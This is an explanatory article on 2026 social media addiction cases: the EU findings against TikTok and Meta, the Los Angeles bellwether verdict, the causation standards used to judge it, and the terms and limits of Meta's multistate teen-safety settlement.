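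The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Hardly any other remedy in these cases addresses what the ranking optimises for, but this demand leaves open what Meta should optimise for instead. A chronological feed and a survey-based one would both qualify, and users might well be better off with one than the other. Breaks also need testing, since the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform increased late-night use.

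These findings are preliminary. Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before any final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and argues that the finding is easier to understand as a strategic and symbolic step. One likely point of dispute is that the Act's binding articles refer to wellbeing but don't mention addiction. The Act mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" only in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty of its own.

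On 6 November, the European Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, separate from the one in February. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes this as harmful when the repeated videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The harm depends little on the amount of use. Someone could watch for twenty minutes a day and see little except extreme dieting, while the same process shows another user three hours of furniture restoration. Turning off autoplay would not change what the feed recommends to either of them.

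### One woman's injury

In the United States, thousands of young people and their families have sued social media companies. Courts first try a few representative cases, known as bellwethers, so that lawyers on both sides can learn how strong their evidence is and what the other cases are worth. The plaintiff in the first bellwether was a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health struggles. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

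In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and that they should have warned that their products could harm young users.

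California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The plaintiff must show that each part of her claim is more likely true than not. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard.

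This test doesn't require a diagnosis, so Meta's argument that the DSM doesn't list social media addiction has little bearing on whether a badly designed product hurt someone. Expert evidence on addiction is still relevant because it can explain how autoplay might keep a child watching after she wanted to stop. But a jury could find for the plaintiff even if it rejected the word "addiction". It could also accept the word and still find for the company because her troubles had other causes. In terms of the working definition, the verdict depended on harm and its cause, with loss of control as one possible link between them.

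Meta responded to the verdict by calling teen mental health "profoundly complex" and arguing that nobody can trace it to one app. Teen mental health is complex, but Meta's conclusion doesn't follow, because one app can still be among several causes, and the substantial-factor test allows for that.

The companies' main legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. After the verdict, Meta said Kaley had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

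Meta's reply depends on whether Kaley would have watched the same videos for just as long without autoplay or infinite scroll. If she would have stopped sooner, those features harmed her, even though other people made the videos. Ranking is harder to classify as design or content, because choosing which videos to show is a design decision about content. A plaintiff who wants to avoid Section 230 has good reason to emphasise autoplay over ranking, so the verdict is weak evidence about what the recommender itself contributed.

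YouTube also argued that it is a video service, not social media. This distinction might matter to a researcher using the Bergen scale, whose questions are about "social media", but a feature such as autoplay works the same way whatever we call the site.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and YouTube followed within a week, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had sided with state prosecutors, found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

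### Critics and defenders of the verdict

Scientific critics object most sharply to the word "addiction". Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) draws on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks that a small number of people use social media so heavily that it seriously impairs their lives, yet cannot stop, and that "maybe addiction is the right word" for them. She thinks it is the wrong word for the vast majority of users, including children. The article itself argues that social media isn't inherently harmful to children and that broad lawsuits and bans would hurt many young people who benefit from it.

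Nesi's view is a good objection to saying that a generation is addicted, but it does not undermine the verdict. The jury had to decide about one woman, Kaley, who could belong to the small group Nesi describes. Nesi argues that keeping the label for compulsive and impairing use strengthens the case against the platforms, because calling everyone addicted shifts attention from the product's design to the diagnosis of individuals and makes companies harder to hold responsible.

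Defenders of the verdict can also cite researchers who, according to Nesi, think compulsive use shares enough with other addictions to justify a diagnosis for treatment. The shared features include loss of control, something like withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Haidt and Rausch go further and argue that social media harms adolescents in general. They may be right, but their argument rests on averages, which are poor evidence of what happened to Kaley. The same problem applies to critics who cite small average effects.

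### Three claims and the proof they need

Lawyers usually distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it did so in one person's case. A product can be capable of causing a harm without having caused most of the cases among its users. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a feed with autoplay and 5,000 of them develop a serious sleep problem, but 4,000 of those 5,000 would have developed one without autoplay.

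Autoplay then causes 1,000 extra cases, which is a strong reason for a regulator to act. But if nobody can tell which of the 5,000 are the extra ones, the chance that autoplay caused any particular teenager's problem is 1,000/5,000, or 20%. A jury with no other evidence should find for the company in all 5,000 cases. If RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, the general formula is

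chance that the exposure caused the harm = (RR − 1)/RR.

The estimated probability that an exposure caused a particular person's harm passes 50% only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a rough threshold when a claim rests on population studies.

In Xiao and colleagues' cohort of US children, those with high addictive use of social media were 2.39 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those with low use. If that whole association were causal, the formula would put the chance that addictive use was responsible in a given case at 1.39/2.39, or about 58%. Four extra hours of daily screen time were associated with odds about 1.41 times as high, which gives 29%. Even on this assumption, which is probably too generous in both cases, screen time alone would not be enough to prove what caused one person's injury, and addictive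 use would only just be enough.

Evidence about a particular person can greatly change the odds that an app harmed them. If a girl slept well until she got the app, and sleeps well again whenever she stays somewhere without her phone, that is fairly persuasive evidence that the app disrupts her sleep, but almost no evidence about its effect on other teenagers.

A duty to assess risk needs less proof than either, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether the design is harmful. If a design has even a modest chance of disturbing the sleep of 100,000 minors, a company should investigate before the harm is certain. The Commission needs more proof to order a design change, because it has to show that its demands are proportionate. That depends on how much the changes would help and what users would lose. The factorial experiments described earlier would be the best evidence on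 both, and a company could run them before or after the Commission tells it to act.

### What internal documents can prove

Internal documents and employees' testimony have done much to make these cases possible. The states' investigation of Meta followed *The Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 reports on the company's leaked research. Their 2023 complaint alleged that Meta knowingly designed features to promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" while publishing "profoundly misleading" reports that played down the effects (Fortune, 2023).

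Internal documents are strongest as evidence of what a company knew. In a negligence case, that knowledge helps show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company should have given a warning. In a deception case, lawyers can compare the company's private findings with its public statements. The Commission also used internal documents to judge whether the companies had ignored information they already had.

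Internal documents are much weaker evidence of causation. The charts in Mississippi's complaint, for example, showed when teenagers used Instagram late at night, but not how it affected them. Project Mercury did have a comparison group, but the fact that it was kept secret doesn't mean it was better designed. Lawyers also choose which documents a jury sees, and jurors may remember a frank message from one worried employee better than a dull but accurate table.

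Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified for the states in August that Meta put profit before safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). His account of what the company was optimising for fits what engineers at several platforms have published, but whether the optimisation injured people is a separate question.

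### The states' settlement

The trial in Oakland began on 18 August 2026, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first states to be heard. They could win many of their claims without proving addiction or showing that a feed had made any child ill. California's consumer laws, for instance, prohibit misleading advertising and unfair business practices, and a federal privacy law forbids companies from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

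On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided their claims. The judge approved the deal after pressing lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that about $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.

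The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours;
- no visible counts of likes;
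- the option of a feed that isn't personalised.

Meta's settlement limits teenagers to two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that time on all of a teenager's accounts counts towards the limit. Teenagers who reach it can use only direct messages and settings, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

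Infinite scroll stays, and so does engagement-based ranking for anyone who doesn't choose the alternative feed. Few users are likely to choose it, because people rarely use such controls. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but the Commission evidently doesn't think that is enough.

Il Foglio's *Beyond the plea bargain* (2026) objects that the parties agreed on a remedy before anyone had defined the problem precisely enough. That description is accurate, so the settlement is not proof that Instagram harms teenagers. But companies and governments often settle because a trial is risky for both, and a precaution can be sensible before the science is complete. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a constitutional objection from some observers, who think the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional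 if a law or a court had imposed them.

The settlement left lawsuits by individuals and school districts open, and the next bellwether soon followed. A 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi sued Meta and Snap, saying that heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Jury selection began in Los Angeles on 28 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). By 30 October Meta had settled with both plaintiffs, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports. On 2 November, with jury selection still under way, their lawyers said that Snap was finalising a settlement too. The case produced no verdict and no public test of the evidence, so Kaley's remains the only bellwether of its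 kind that a jury has decided.

### What a two-hour cap assumes

The two-hour limit applies to every American under 18 on Facebook and Instagram, including those who fully control their use and are not harmed by it. Still, several of its details suggest that it does not treat more than two hours as harmful in itself. Users can still message friends after reaching the limit, so the parties apparently did not object to all time on the apps. A parent can also lift the limit without proving anything.

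The two-hour limit would also become one hour on each platform if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopted similar terms. A teenager who uses only Instagram would go from two hours to one, while one who divides the time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two. Someone who used all five platforms could spend five hours a day on them without exceeding any limit. The two-hour limit is therefore unlikely to mark the point at which a feed becomes harmful, since that point would not depend on whether TikTok had signed an agreement.

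The cap makes more sense as a practical proxy, like a speed limit. A speed limit slows plenty of drivers who would have arrived safely anyway, and we accept it because police can measure speed but not judgement. Hours on a feed are also easy to measure, but they are a weak guide to harm, whereas the danger of a crash rises reliably with speed. A mistake matters less with the cap, though. The anxious sixteen-year-old in the online theatre group might reach the limit while doing something good for her, and her parents can then turn the cap off.

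The default limit also addresses one of the Commission's complaints, that parental controls help only the children of parents with time and skill, because the limit stays in place if a parent does nothing. It is harder for a teenager to dismiss than a reminder, and the compulsory pauses might interrupt some automatic viewing.

Critics reply that a cap on time doesn't change the feed. A cap can't help someone whose two hours consist of videos about self-harm. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre likewise says that the harm is "not simply about time spent online" and depends on what young people repeatedly see. One critic quoted by PBS compared a cap to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two hours of drinking is much better than six, and it assumes that the feed is harmful from the first minute.

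For Ines, the night block would matter far more than the cap. If she watched on Instagram and lived in the United States, her feed would stop at midnight instead of two. She could still move to TikTok or YouTube, much as participants in *Digital Addiction* moved to other apps, which is the best argument for including the other platforms. Daniel gets much less because he is an adult. Meta told PBS that adults can adopt some of the controls individually, such as daily time-limit reminders, but can't opt into the full settings for teenagers. For months, Daniel has been trying to give himself roughly that, a hard limit he couldn't override.

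The settlement's protections apply until a user turns 18, so if researchers had the data, they could estimate the effects by comparing use, sleep and mood among people just below and just above that age, who should otherwise be very similar. This would test all the protections together, not the cap alone. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's internal data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Lewis Mitchell, a data scientist at Adelaide University, says in AusSMC's *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* that Meta's restrictions on data access will make it difficult for scientists to measure the effects independently.
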